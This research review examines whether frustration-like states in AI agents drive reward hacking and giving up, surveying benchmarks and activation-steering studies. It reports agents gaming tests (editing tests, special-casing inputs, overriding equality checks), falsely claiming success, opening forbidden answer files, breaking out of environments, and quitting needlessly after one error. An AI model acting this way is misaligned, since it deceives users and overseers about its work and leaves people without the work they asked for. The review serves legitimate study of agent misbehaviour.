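# Frustration-like states as drivers of task abandonment and corner-cutting by AI agents

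## What is claimed, and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor and seeing the result of each action. After repeated failures, some agents write sentences that would signal frustration or desperation in a person. Some go on to abandon the task or to cheat by rewriting the tests that check their work or copying answers they were told not to use. It is an open question whether a state resembling frustration inside the model makes it more likely to cheat or give up, or whether hard tasks produce both the words and the behavior without one causing the other.

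In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) asked Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B model to fix a bug in astropy, a Python library for astronomy. No program could pass all the tests, because one check expected 0001 in the output and another expected 0003. The instructions forbade changes to the tests. The agent submitted fix after fix, and the tests kept failing. In one run it then wrote that, looking more carefully, "I think the test has a typo". It cheated in 97% of its runs on this task, usually by editing the test on grounds like these, and typically made its first edit around turn 45.

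That sentence is calm, but GPT-OSS-20B, a model from OpenAI, wrote in a different tone in the same study. It had to solve a programming problem by itself, but it had access to a function called zzz that returned the right answer. After 23 failures it wrote "we cannot produce solution", added that it "might cheat" by using zzz, and then cheated.

Repeated failure can also end without cheating. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a run in which a broken tool returned nothing 847 times in a row. Its model Claude Mythos Preview wrote code comments such as "# This is getting desperate", then apologised that it could not answer. Any account of frustration and cheating has to cover all three runs.

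### Cheating, giving up and failing honestly

Corner-cutting means any unapproved shortcut to apparent success. Most of the experiments concern one form, reward hacking, which means passing the check on a task without doing what was asked. Editing the astropy test and calling zzz are both reward hacking. Opening an answer key against instructions is corner-cutting even if it doesn't lead to a pass.

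Giving up, or task abandonment, means stopping work on a task that the agent could still advance, whether or not it admits that it has stopped. *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) lists this among the risks of distress-like states, because a model might drop a task to reduce the distress, as people do. An honest failure is a run that ends with the task unsolved, no cheating and no false claim of success.

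Researchers often make cheating easy to count by setting an impossible task, meaning one where no legitimate solution can pass every check. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) made such tasks from ordinary coding problems. In some, one expected value was changed, so that a function that should return 4 had to return 5. In others, the correct check was kept and a contradictory one was added, as in the astropy task. An agent can't satisfy both the written specification and the tests, so any agent that passes the tests has cheated.

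For some runs, a researcher must know whether the task was solvable to tell an honest failure from giving up. An agent that stops and reports a broken test on an impossible task has done the right thing, and the run is an honest failure, because the agent could not have made any further progress. In one variant of their experiment, Zhong and colleagues gave agents a phrase to submit that flagged the task for a human and ended the run. The same report about a solvable task with sound tests would count as giving up, however sincere it sounded.

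An agent that stops early and says it is done is harder to classify. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) uses the term "false success" for cases where the agent claims completion but the state of the system contradicts it. In one example, an airline agent announces a $686 refund that appears nowhere in the database. Of 1,730 failed customer-service runs, Advani classed 616 as false success, 753 as honest failure and 361 as ambiguous. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a milder instance, in which a coding agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had pushed the work to a different branch from the one the request tracked. Neither example is an honest failure, because the agent's claim was false. The agent gave up if it could have done more, and it also cut a corner if it used the claim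 to make the work look finished. The transcript seldom shows whether the agent knew its claim was false.

The score helps even less. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, scripted three runs in which an agent had to match six orders with delivery records. Each run ended with a visible score of 100% and only half the work right:

- In one, the agent recorded all six orders and made mistakes in three.
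- In another, it did three and marked all six complete.
- In the last, it did three and deleted the others from the list that the score covered.

Kezendirane separates the careless run from the two manipulated ones by undoing the suspect step and recomputing the score. The score stays at 100% for the careless run and falls to 50% for the manipulated ones. The method detects manipulation but, as Kezendirane notes, cannot distinguish a deliberate shortcut from confusion.

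Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, use a stricter standard. They call a pass unearned when it does not reflect a real solution, and they count it as reward hacking only if the record shows that the agent used a concrete bypass, that it did so knowingly (unless the act is deceptive in itself), and that the bypass bore on the grade. The experiments on frustration mostly use the looser standard, which considers only what the agent did. That is easier to defend when the instructions explicitly forbid the shortcut, as they do in the astropy task.

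### Where a frustration-like state can show

A frustration-like state is a condition in a model that is triggered by failure or rejection and has effects similar to those of human frustration or desperation. Researchers look for it in the model's words, its answers to questions about itself, and its activations, which are the numbers it computes internally while processing each token (a word or piece of a word).

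Frustration is easiest to measure in a model's words. Soligo and colleagues used a second language model as a judge to grade the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. An apology for repeated failure followed by a plan to re-examine the problem scores 1 or 2, "Why is my brain struggling?" gets a 5 or 6, and the top grades go to incoherent breakdown. When a different judge regraded 260 replies, 78% of its grades were within one point of the original, so expressed frustration can be measured fairly consistently. But the grades only measure how the model writes, which training can change without changing much else.

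Researchers can also ask a model about its state. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, gave Google's Gemma 3 27B a standard psychological questionnaire, PANAS, which scores negative mood from 10 to 50. They asked the questions in a copy of the conversation so that the questions wouldn't appear in the run itself.

These measures can disagree. When Jhaveri and colleagues rejected every answer that Gemma gave to impossible puzzles, the judge graded its replies as highly frustrated while an internal measure of frustration did not change significantly. A neutral turn then brought the written frustration back down, but Gemma's questionnaire answers stayed negative. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports that strengthening a desperation pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations increased cheating, in some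 cases with no emotional wording. A finding about one measure therefore cannot be applied to the others without a separate test.

Some of this literature uses a broader term, functional welfare. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov introduced it in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* to mean a model's estimate of how well or badly it is doing relative to its goals. Jhaveri and colleagues extend it to include the welfare-like dispositions and behaviour that vary with that estimate. A frustration-like state would be a state of low functional welfare.

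### Building, reading and steering a direction

The activation at a given token and layer is a list of numbers, typically thousands of them, so it can be treated as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. A direction is a pattern in that space that stands for one concept. To find it, researchers take two sets of texts that differ in the concept, run both through the model, and subtract one average activation from the other. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues used short stories about everyday jobs, such as tuning a piano or migrating a database. In one set the job goes badly and in the other it goes well:

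$$\mathbf{d} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{badly}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{well}}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{d}} = \frac{\mathbf{d}}{\lVert \mathbf{d} \rVert}$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is an average activation and $\hat{\mathbf{d}}$ is the direction rescaled to length 1. They call this direction task badness. A reading $r$ is the share of an activation's length that lies along the direction:

$$r = \frac{\mathbf{h} \cdot \hat{\mathbf{d}}}{\lVert \mathbf{h} \rVert}$$

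Steering adds or subtracts the direction while the model runs. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the size of the push as a fraction of the activation's length:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha \lVert \mathbf{h} \rVert \, \hat{\mathbf{d}}$$

Suppose a model's activation at each token had only two numbers. If the going-badly stories average (5, 40) and the going-well stories average (1, 40), the difference is (4, 0), which scales to a direction of (1, 0). An activation of (6, 99.8) has a length of about 100 and a component of 6 along that direction, so the reading is 6%. Steering at $\alpha = -0.25$ subtracts 25% of the length, or 25, along the direction and leaves (−19, 99.8).

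The push in this example is large enough to move the reading well past zero, to a level the model might never reach unaided. The pushes in the real experiments were also large relative to natural changes. In Qwen, the natural rise in task badness before a cheat was about a tenth the size of a push of 0.25. Steering therefore shows what a strong push along a direction does, but not how much the ordinary drift contributes to behavior.

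A direction also picks up anything else that differs between the two sets of texts. If the stories of failure were more emotional, the direction would mix failure with emotion, so Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues instructed the models that wrote the stories to leave out feelings and never to state how the job was going. Even with such precautions, researchers choose what to call a direction, and similar names are weak evidence that two directions measure the same thing. In *The Value Axis* (2026), Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey built a direction in Qwen3-8B that they describe as tracking how likely the current attempt is to succeed, which sounds close to task badness with the sign reversed. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues rebuilt it in their own Qwen model, it was almost perpendicular to their task badness direction, perhaps because the two teams built them so differently.

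One way to check a reading is to vary a single number in a fixed sentence. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues told their models that a fix had failed for the Nth time and that the test run had taken M seconds. The reading rose with N but showed no comparable rise with M. Steering experiments need a random direction as a control, because any large enough push can disturb a model. Jhaveri and colleagues found that steering Gemma towards desperation lowered its misbehaviour by about 4 percentage points, about as much as a random push of the same size did.

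### Four claims

Someone who connects frustration with misconduct in AI agents may mean any of four things, in rising order of strength:

1. The state comes before the misconduct. Signs of it rise during a run, ahead of the cheating or the giving up.
2. The state predicts the misconduct. Among agents that have failed equally often, those in a stronger state are more likely to misbehave.
3. The state causes the misconduct. Raising or lowering it, with the task unchanged, changes how often agents misbehave.
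4. Changing the state makes agents behave better. They cheat and give up less, and they still do their work and notice their mistakes.

None of these depends on whether models feel anything, because they concern text, questionnaire answers, activations and actions, which researchers can record and compare.

Showing that a frustration-like state comes before cheating is easy but proves little, since failures also pile up before a cheat and a hard task could produce both the state and the cheating. Showing that the state predicts cheating requires comparing runs that cheated with runs that failed without cheating. In GPT-OSS-20B, on the problems with the zzz function, the task-badness reading separated cheating runs from solved ones but not from runs that failed without cheating.

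A claim that a frustration-like state causes a behaviour requires an experiment that changes the state and includes a control. A claim that the change improves behaviour requires further evidence, because a model can stop one form of cheating without behaving better overall. Under the strongest negative steering, Qwen never edited the astropy test, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that the failing test had passed. Better behaviour also doesn't establish that reduced frustration caused it. Jhaveri and colleagues trained versions of Gemma that wrote with less frustration and broke fewer rules after repeated rejection. Those versions also broke fewer rules after neutral conversations, where there was little frustration to remove, so much of the improvement may have had another cause.

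## Corner-cutting by coding agents on impossible or repeatedly failing tasks

Coding agents cheat often enough that researchers have built benchmarks to study when they do it. Most of these benchmarks record actions, such as editing a test or opening an answer file. Few score the tone of the agent's writing, and even fewer measure its activations, so the benchmarks show which conditions increase cheating but not the model's state at the time. The conditions are still useful evidence, because if frustration drives cheating, agents should cheat more as tasks get harder, failures accumulate and users lose patience. More capable agents should cheat less because they fail less.

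### How ImpossibleBench counts cheating

Zhong and colleagues built ImpossibleBench from two existing collections of coding problems, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench. LiveCodeBench tasks require writing a single function that solves a puzzle, and SWE-bench tasks require fixing a real bug in a large open-source project. They had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite the tests, either by changing one expected value (a "one-off" task) or by adding a contradictory test (a "conflicting" task).

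A faulty rewrite of the tests could leave a task solvable. For the SWE-bench problems, Zhong and colleagues therefore ran the new tests on the known correct fix and on the untouched code, and discarded any task where either the fix or the code passed, which left 349 tasks. They had no reference solutions for the 103 LiveCodeBench problems, so they could not check those this way.

The instructions told agents to prioritize the specification and not to edit the tests. Since an agent can pass only by cheating, its pass rate is its cheating rate, and nobody has to judge its motives or interpret its transcript. The rate excludes failed attempts to cheat, so it understates how often agents try.

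The agents cheated in four ways:

- They edited the test. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed one assertion and added a comment arguing that the reversed version was correct.
- They wrote a special case, meaning code that recognises the input used in the test and returns the wrong answer the test expects.
- They changed what "equal" means. One test required a value to equal two different strings, and OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote a class whose objects counted as equal to any string.
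- They kept a hidden count. Sonnet 3.7 made a function return one answer on its first call in a test and another on its second.

Only the first method breaks the rule against editing tests, but the other three still violate the specification, and some take considerable ingenuity. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models mostly edited tests, while GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 used all four methods.

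In the original 2025 experiments, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Stricter instructions and an option to flag a broken task sharply lowered some models' cheating rates.

### Rates for newer models

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested three Anthropic models on the LiveCodeBench half of ImpossibleBench. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 90 one-off tasks (43%), Claude Opus 5.5 on 5 of 90, and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 2 of 60. Each time, the model cheated by writing a special case. No model passed any of the conflicting tasks, which a single special case cannot satisfy.

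*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports very different figures for two of the same models. Each model made 120 attempts at impossible coding tasks, under three levels of pressure. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, and they reported the contradictory test in 238 of their 240 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of its 120 runs, and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120.

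Sonnet's cheating rate was thus 43% in one study and zero in the other. Differences in the prompts may explain much of the gap. When Ghosh added one sentence telling Sonnet not to special-case tests, its cheats on the same 60 tasks fell from 22 to 1. Because cheating rates depend on the set-up as well as the model, comparing them across studies is weak evidence of whether models are getting better or worse.

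Researchers disagree about whether all of these passes count as cheating. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CheatBench* that an agent faced with an inconsistent test may reasonably try to repair it and say so. Ghosh's transcripts are partial evidence against this reading. Sonnet and Opus did not mention the special case in the text they wrote while working in any of their 52 cheats, so these were not openly declared repairs. But the agents disclosed it every time Ghosh asked for a final report.

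Phan and colleagues also showed how much an agent's interpretation of an impossible task can affect its behavior. They repeated an earlier chess experiment in which the agent could query a chess engine through its workspace. The original prompt said that the test would measure the agent's ability to beat the best chess algorithms, which no language model can do on its own. When they changed the prompt to refer to "other players" instead, the share of games in which the agent used the engine fell from 90% to 15% for GPT-6 Astra and from 30% to zero for Claude Fable 5.1. An agent told to do something impossible may conclude that the user wants it to use whatever tools it can find.

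### Tasks that look solvable

For this reason, CheatBench avoids tasks that are obviously broken. Each of its environments has an assignment that implies honest work, a planted clue that leads to a way of cheating, and a defined act that counts as cheating. In one, the agent has to use the visible contents of a photograph to work out where it was taken. The image's metadata names a file containing the reference coordinates. Noticing the clue is allowed, but trying to read the file counts as cheating. The benchmark's ten categories range from mathematical research and protein design to board games and software repair.

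Honest work cannot pass some of the checkers, although success looks possible. The protein checker accepts only a few planted sequences, and the checker for a jigsaw-counting task rejects the correct count. Because the agent is rejected repeatedly for no visible reason, these environments fit the frustration explanation better than a test with an obvious contradiction does.

In one run, Claude Opus 5 was designing a protein for an assessment by its manager, and the checker rejected seven designs. The agent then searched for a colleague's successful submission and found the file. It wrote that it should not look, because passing off someone else's work would misrepresent its abilities, but its next command opened the file. The messages that Phan and colleagues quote are calm throughout, so a judge grading expressed frustration would have found little evidence of it.

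The nine agents' overall cheating scores ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for xAI's Grok 4.7, with Claude Fable 5.1 at 46% and GPT-6 Astra at 47%. Scores also differed widely between categories, so an agent's record on one kind of coding task is a poor guide to its behavior on others. GPT-6 Sol, for example, scored 72% overall but 0% in software repair, where cheating meant looking for the existing fix in the project's history.

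*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested a similar range of behaviour in eight settings. The paper uses "specification gaming" to mean an unintended action that scores well, which is close to reward hacking. In a data-entry setting, the agent has to summarise several articles, but one file is empty. The agent games the task if it invents a summary for that file. In a sales setting, there are too few valid sales to meet the quota, but the agent can meet it by logging invalid ones. Two settings use LiveCodeBench problems with one wrong test, much like ImpossibleBench.

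The remaining settings are more relevant to the role of frustration because several involve no failure at all. In one, the model answers a single multiple-choice question after learning that the grader will give the most points to a particular wrong answer. In another, an email assistant decides whether its user should see a message recommending a rival assistant. The multiple-choice setting, the sales setting and the easy coding problems had the three highest average gaming rates in the suite. Reward hacking therefore does not require repeated failure, although repeated failure could still make it more likely.

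### Harder tasks

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents on hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Overreaching meant knowingly going beyond what the user had allowed, for instance by breaking out of a restricted environment. Deception included lying to users and erasing evidence. METR, an independent evaluator, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, drawing on incidents from the companies' published and private reports and from its own tests.

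Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power, so the misconduct seems to have been aimed at completing the task at hand. But a collection of incidents cannot establish how much more often agents misbehave on hard tasks than on easy ones, because that would require examining easy tasks just as closely.

Some comparisons suggest that models are more likely to cheat on harder tasks. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested eight models on twenty coding tasks, running each model three times per task. It treats a wide spread in a task's scores as a sign that the task lies at the edge of what models can solve. More models tended to attempt cheating on tasks with wider spreads, and the two tasks with no cheating attempts had some of the narrowest spreads. This is an imperfect measure of difficulty, since a task that every model fails would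 also have a narrow spread. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites another benchmark on which models that behaved well on standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder variants. It also cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early set of tasks that involved recreating complex programs without seeing their source code.

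ImpossibleBench found the opposite. Agents cheated more often on the impossible versions of SWE-bench problems that were easier in their original form. Zhong and colleagues suggest that agents may need longer to understand a complicated codebase, even just to take a shortcut. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues likewise found some of their highest rates of cheating on the easy coding problems.

Part of the explanation may be how cheating is counted. An agent is counted as cheating only if it passes every test, including the valid ones. On an easy problem, it can solve everything except the false test and then needs only one special case to pass that too. On a hard problem, it may write the same special case but still fail other tests, so its cheating isn't counted.

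An honest agent cannot pass any ImpossibleBench task, however simple the underlying problem, whereas on an ordinary task difficulty determines whether honest work can succeed. The results are compatible if agents cheat most when honest work falls short of the required score and a workable cheat is readily available. Both a frustrated agent and one that simply pursued the score would behave that way.

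### Repeated failure

If failure pushes agents towards cheating, they should cheat more after several rejections than at the start. ImpossibleBench offers a rough test, because it normally lets an agent submit repeatedly and tells it which tests failed. Averaged over models, allowing multiple submissions raised cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38% and honest passes on the original tasks from 80% to 83%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that agents may be more inclined to cheat after legitimate attempts fail.

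Further submissions also provide further chances, however, and the rate would rise even if rejection had no effect on the agent. If each submission carried an independent 33% chance of cheating, two would already bring the total to 55%:

$$1 - (1 - 0.33)^2 \approx 0.55$$

The actual rise was only 5 points, which suggests that most of the agents that cheated did not need a rejected submission to start cheating. But the agents could run commands in these experiments, so they may have seen tests fail before submitting anything.

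Ghosh examined the timing of cheats using 55 runs with a cheat and 305 without one. The median cheat came at the agent's fourth turn. In 16 cases the agent put the special case into its first version of the code, before running any test. The other 39 cheats came after at least one failed test run, but many runs without a cheat also had failed tests. Ghosh compared the length of the failing streak in the two groups using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen run with a cheat had a longer streak than a randomly chosen run without one. The result was 0.517, where 0.5 means that streak length does not help tell the groups apart. A second batch of Sonnet runs gave 0.634, but the uncertainty range still included 0.5.

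This is the most direct evidence in these benchmarks against an effect of accumulated failure, but Ghosh planned the analysis after collecting the data, and the tasks were short. The agent could also read the file containing the false test at the outset, so it could see the contradiction before struggling with it. In the astropy task, by contrast, Qwen typically first edited the test around turn 45, and an agent that cheats that late may have a different reason from one that cheats on turn 4.

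Models sometimes cheat more in longer runs. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones. A model that went looking for the hidden solution could find it. Models often played several games before they first used it. They had both won and lost by then, so the delay could equally reflect a reaction to losing or the time needed to discover the trick. A model that had cheated once was also much more likely to cheat again. *SpecBench* (2026) reports that the gap between agents' visible scores and the real quality of their work widened as they were given more steps.

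Over an ordinary run, an agent's failures, time spent, discoveries and practice all increase together. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) adds another possible cause of corner-cutting, the spread of cheating from one agent to another. To separate the effect of failure from these other factors, researchers would need to restart agents from the same point with different histories of failure, which these benchmarks do not do.

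### Pressure from the user

*Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a user keeps demanding a better result. The researchers gave 13 agents 34 machine-learning tasks based on Kaggle competitions. Each agent had to write a program that made predictions, and its workspace contained a public test set with the correct answers. The researchers kept a second, private test set hidden. After each of up to 30 rounds, a simulated user reported the public score and asked for an improvement.

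Chen and colleagues counted an agent as exploiting the score if it used the public answers as a shortcut, usually by copying them into its predictions or training on them. They found this in 403 of 1,326 runs, including at least one run of each of the 34 tasks. Llama 3.3 70B was the only agent that never did it. Two language models screened the runs, and the one that made the final decision agreed with the majority of human annotators on 92% of a sample.

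To test the effect of pressure, they varied the user's tone on three tasks with four agents. That gave 12 runs at each level:

| Pressure | Typical message | Runs with an exploit by round 5 | Average round of first exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | "Nice improvement." | 3 of 12 | 19.67 |
| Medium | "Better, but keep going." | 7 of 12 | 8.17 |
| High | "This still is not enough!!!" | 9 of 12 | 4.08 |
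| Extreme | Swearing and insults | 5 of 12 | 12.17 |

The pattern from low to high pressure matches the prediction of a frustration account. But the messages changed in content as well as tone. At the high level, the user demanded a clear jump in the score by the next round, implying that the score mattered more than the method. An agent could respond to that demand without any change in a frustration-like state.

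The user was most abusive at the extreme level, yet the results there fell between those for low and medium pressure, which doesn't fit well with the idea that hostility itself causes the exploits. With only 12 runs per level, chance could explain the reversal. Very hostile messages may also disrupt an agent's work in general, since its private scores were worst at this level.

Some of these exploits may reflect unclear rules. The standard prompt did not forbid using the public answers. Once Chen and colleagues explicitly forbade it, the share of runs with an exploit fell from 100% to 8.3% in the same small set of tasks and agents.

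In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, the level of pressure made no difference to whether some models cheated. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never cheated at any of the three levels, and Gemini 3.6 Flash always did. The pressure may still have affected these models internally.

### More capable models

In Chen and colleagues' user-pressure study, agents that did better on the hidden private tests tended to exploit the public score more often. The Spearman correlation between the agents' rankings on these two measures was 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after thirty, where 1 means the rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. GPT-5.4 exploited the public score in 97% of its runs.

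Distress alone would not predict this, because the agents with the best private results were making the most real progress and so should have had the least cause for frustration. Distress could still explain it if stronger models react more intensely to the same setback, or if the user's constant demands mattered more than actual progress. Chen and colleagues did not measure the agents' states, so their data cannot show whether distress played a role.

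A simpler explanation is that cheating takes skill, because an agent has to notice a shortcut and carry it out. In *ProgramBench* (2026), models with internet access had to rebuild a program from scratch and were told not to cheat. A panel of judge models flagged cheating on 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 20% for Gemini 3 Flash, mostly because the agent had looked up the source code. The panel flagged 1% of tasks for the smaller GPT-5 mini. These rates are rough, since the judges disagreed on 40–57% of tasks for the three stronger models.

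On matched CheatBench tasks, the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than newer models did, and they also cheated less often after finding one. Skill at finding clues therefore does not fully explain the difference in cheating between older and newer models.

Cheating does not consistently rise or fall with model capability. Newer Claude models cheated less than Sonnet 3.7 on ImpossibleBench. Opus 5.5 had the lowest score on CheatBench, and in Ghosh's study the mid-sized Sonnet cheated far more than the larger Opus or the smaller Haiku. Rogero calls the evidence mixed, citing SpecBench as a case where more capable models cheated less. Differences in how developers train their models may matter more than capability.

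Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues have the best evidence for an effect of training. They compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, the second model was produced by training the first further, partly with reinforcement learning for reasoning, which rewards a model for reaching answers that an automatic check accepts. Gaming rates rose in every pair, by 32% to 170% relative to the earlier model. Averaged by setting, the relative increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% elsewhere. Some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the complicated settings to cheat, so part of the rise reflects greater skill. But the increase was largest in coding, where much of this training takes place, as one would expect if models learn during training that passing the check is what counts. A model that has learned this could cheat on an impossible task without anything resembling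 frustration.

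## Giving up on a task

An agent that cannot pass a check honestly can also stop trying. It may report honestly that the task cannot be done, stop early and claim to have finished, drop the task after a single error or disappointing result, or quit while writing as though the situation were hopeless. Only the last of these involves expressed frustration by definition, and it has the least data.

### Honest reports that a task cannot be done

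In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents know when to stop by building 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. One task in each pair can be done as asked. The other differs by a single change that makes it wrong to go ahead, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two records that contradict each other. An agent earns credit for a pair only if it carries out the sound task and explicitly refuses or asks for clarification on the faulty one, so an agent that always refuses or always goes ahead scores zero.

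The 17 models scored between 33.0% (GPT-4o) and 59.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Their errors were mostly failures to stop. On average, they passed 80.6% of the sound tasks but only 59.1% of the faulty ones. When the fault became apparent only during the work, 74% of the failures to stop happened after a tool had already returned the evidence. Some agents cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory.

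In 17.8% of the runs on faulty tasks, the agent avoided the harmful action but never told the user that it was declining. In another 2.6%, it took the action and then claimed to have refused. Models that completed the sound task in a pair were no more likely to stop on the faulty one, which suggests that skill alone does not lead to honest stopping. These tasks involve no long run of failures, so they cannot show whether frustration affects the decision to stop.

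Discouraging agents from stopping can lead them to break rules. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, gave four models tasks that they could not complete without breaking a documented rule. In one, the agent had to shrink a set of records below a size limit, but the set was still too large after the agent deleted everything the rules allowed, and the remaining records were under a legal hold. In every task, the agent could stop and report the problem. Lee and colleagues then told the agent not to leave the task unfinished and reminded it each time it tried to stop early, up to six times. The share of runs with violations rose from 29.2% to 58.3%.

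A simulated user who asked the agent to justify each action undid most of this increase. In the three open models, the violation rate was 68.8% with the added pressure and no user, 41.7% with the questioning user, and 38.9% without the pressure. Lee and colleagues scored only what the agents did, so the reminders may have produced something like frustration or simply signaled to the agents that finishing mattered more than the rule. Either way, an intervention that makes agents less willing to quit may lead some to break rules instead.

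### Stopping early and claiming success

Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, gave nine models long software projects divided into steps, with two to four hours for each step. Only 12% of failed steps ended within five minutes of the time limit, and for six of the models the median failed step used between 24% and 37% of the time allowed.

The agents' final reports give some idea of why they stopped. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported the work as complete and mentioned no gaps. In 26%, it listed specific failing checks or missing features and stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. Another 19% ended without a report, and the agent cited the time limit in only 3%.

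The clearest cases of giving up are the agents that openly listed gaps and stopped. Many of those that reported success may have mistakenly believed they were finished, rather than being unwilling to continue. They typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed, but an agent that misreads the specification writes tests with the same mistake. Others had evidence of a defect and dismissed it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash saw an error value where the documentation required a zero, accepted it because the older code did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left.

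Other benchmarks show the same pattern:

- In *CURA* (2026), 64 of 71 failed computer-use tasks ended with a claim of completion.
- *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 failures by one agent on command-line tasks. In 35 of them, the agent's final report stated that it had verified every requirement.
- In *DeployBench* (2026), agents had to get published research code running. They chose to stop in 102 of 181 failed runs and reported success in 60 of those.

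"Early" here means before the budget ran out, not after less work than a success takes. Zeng and colleagues compared sessions by the same model on the same step and found that failed sessions lasted about as long as successful ones, with a median ratio of 1.05. In *CURA*, failures took a median of 23 steps, against 10 for solved tasks. If discouragement were cutting the work short, we might expect failed sessions to be shorter, although harder work could also lengthen them and hide the effect.

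Fu, in *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, offers an explanation that does not involve frustration. Fu describes agents that guess in their reasoning which tests a grader will probably run, write a few easy versions, and declare the task done as soon as these pass. Fu distinguishes this from reward hacking because the agent does not tamper with anything or exploit a loophole. Fu's explanation is that training has taught the model to satisfy the grader it imagines, so it stops early when it imagines a grader that checks little. This fits what Zeng and colleagues saw, but Fu is drawing on experience of training agents and does not report how often it happens.

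### Quitting after one setback

*ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 47 tasks in simulated shopping, messaging and other applications, where tools sometimes failed at random. Agents could often recover by retrying or using another tool, but some models treated a temporary error as permanent and politely explained why they could not continue. Li and colleagues call this "strategic defeatism" and found it most often in OpenAI's GPT-5 models.

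GPT-5.1 made an average of 2.55 valid tool calls per task and completed 19% of the tasks. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 10.23 calls and completed 55%, while human volunteers averaged 10.11 and completed 94%. GPT-5.1 also made the fewest unwanted changes of any model, so it could have stopped early out of trained caution just as easily as out of something like defeat.

The options available to an agent may also affect whether it gives up. *Drift-Bench* (2026) compares two runs of one task in which the first tool returned the same error, "No result found". In one run, the agent moved on to the next part of the task and succeeded. In the other, it could ask the user for clarification, but it gave up at once without asking. With only one pair of runs, this difference could be due to chance.

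Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AGON*, report similar behavior from a system that automates research. After a first negative result, its agents would conclude that an idea was infeasible and stop, where a human researcher would suspect a bug. After repeated failures, the system sometimes announced that it was waiting for a human decision when none was needed, which once wasted a night of computing time. Sun and colleagues call this "learned helplessness". They also describe a disguised form, in which the system declared a project ready to write up while key experiments were unfinished.

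Sun and colleagues attribute all of this to a lack of motivation, but they give no rates and did not compare these agents with others that had not failed. Accumulated frustration is a poor explanation for quitting after the first negative result, because none has had time to accumulate. It better explains the system that stopped after many failures, but a reasonable estimate that the next attempt would fail could also explain that case.

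### Hurrying near a limit

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and long tasks can fill it. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, coined the term "context anxiety" for a habit it noticed in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to fischerafael's *The model that learned to worry*, the model took shortcuts and wrapped up early when it believed it was near the end of its window, and it consistently underestimated how much space it had left.

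*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) studied this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. A puzzle with $n$ disks takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, so adding disks makes it longer in a predictable way. Even the largest puzzles fitted within the models' limits. A panel of judge models looked for statements that the task was too long to complete. The share of failures in which a model made such a claim and gave up ranged from 5.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 73.4% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. It was 10.7% for Sonnet 4.5, the model that had prompted the term.

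To separate this worry from difficulty, they fitted the following model:

$$Y_{idm} = \alpha + \beta C_{idm} + \mu_m + \gamma_d + \varepsilon_{idm}$$

Here $Y$ records whether model $m$ solved puzzle $i$ with $d$ disks, and $C$ records whether the judges found context anxiety. The terms $\mu_m$ and $\gamma_d$ remove average differences between models and between disk counts. The estimate of $\beta$ was −0.153, so the same model was about 15 percentage points less accurate on puzzles of the same size when it expressed context anxiety. Part of that gap exists by definition, since an abandoned puzzle counts as unsolved.

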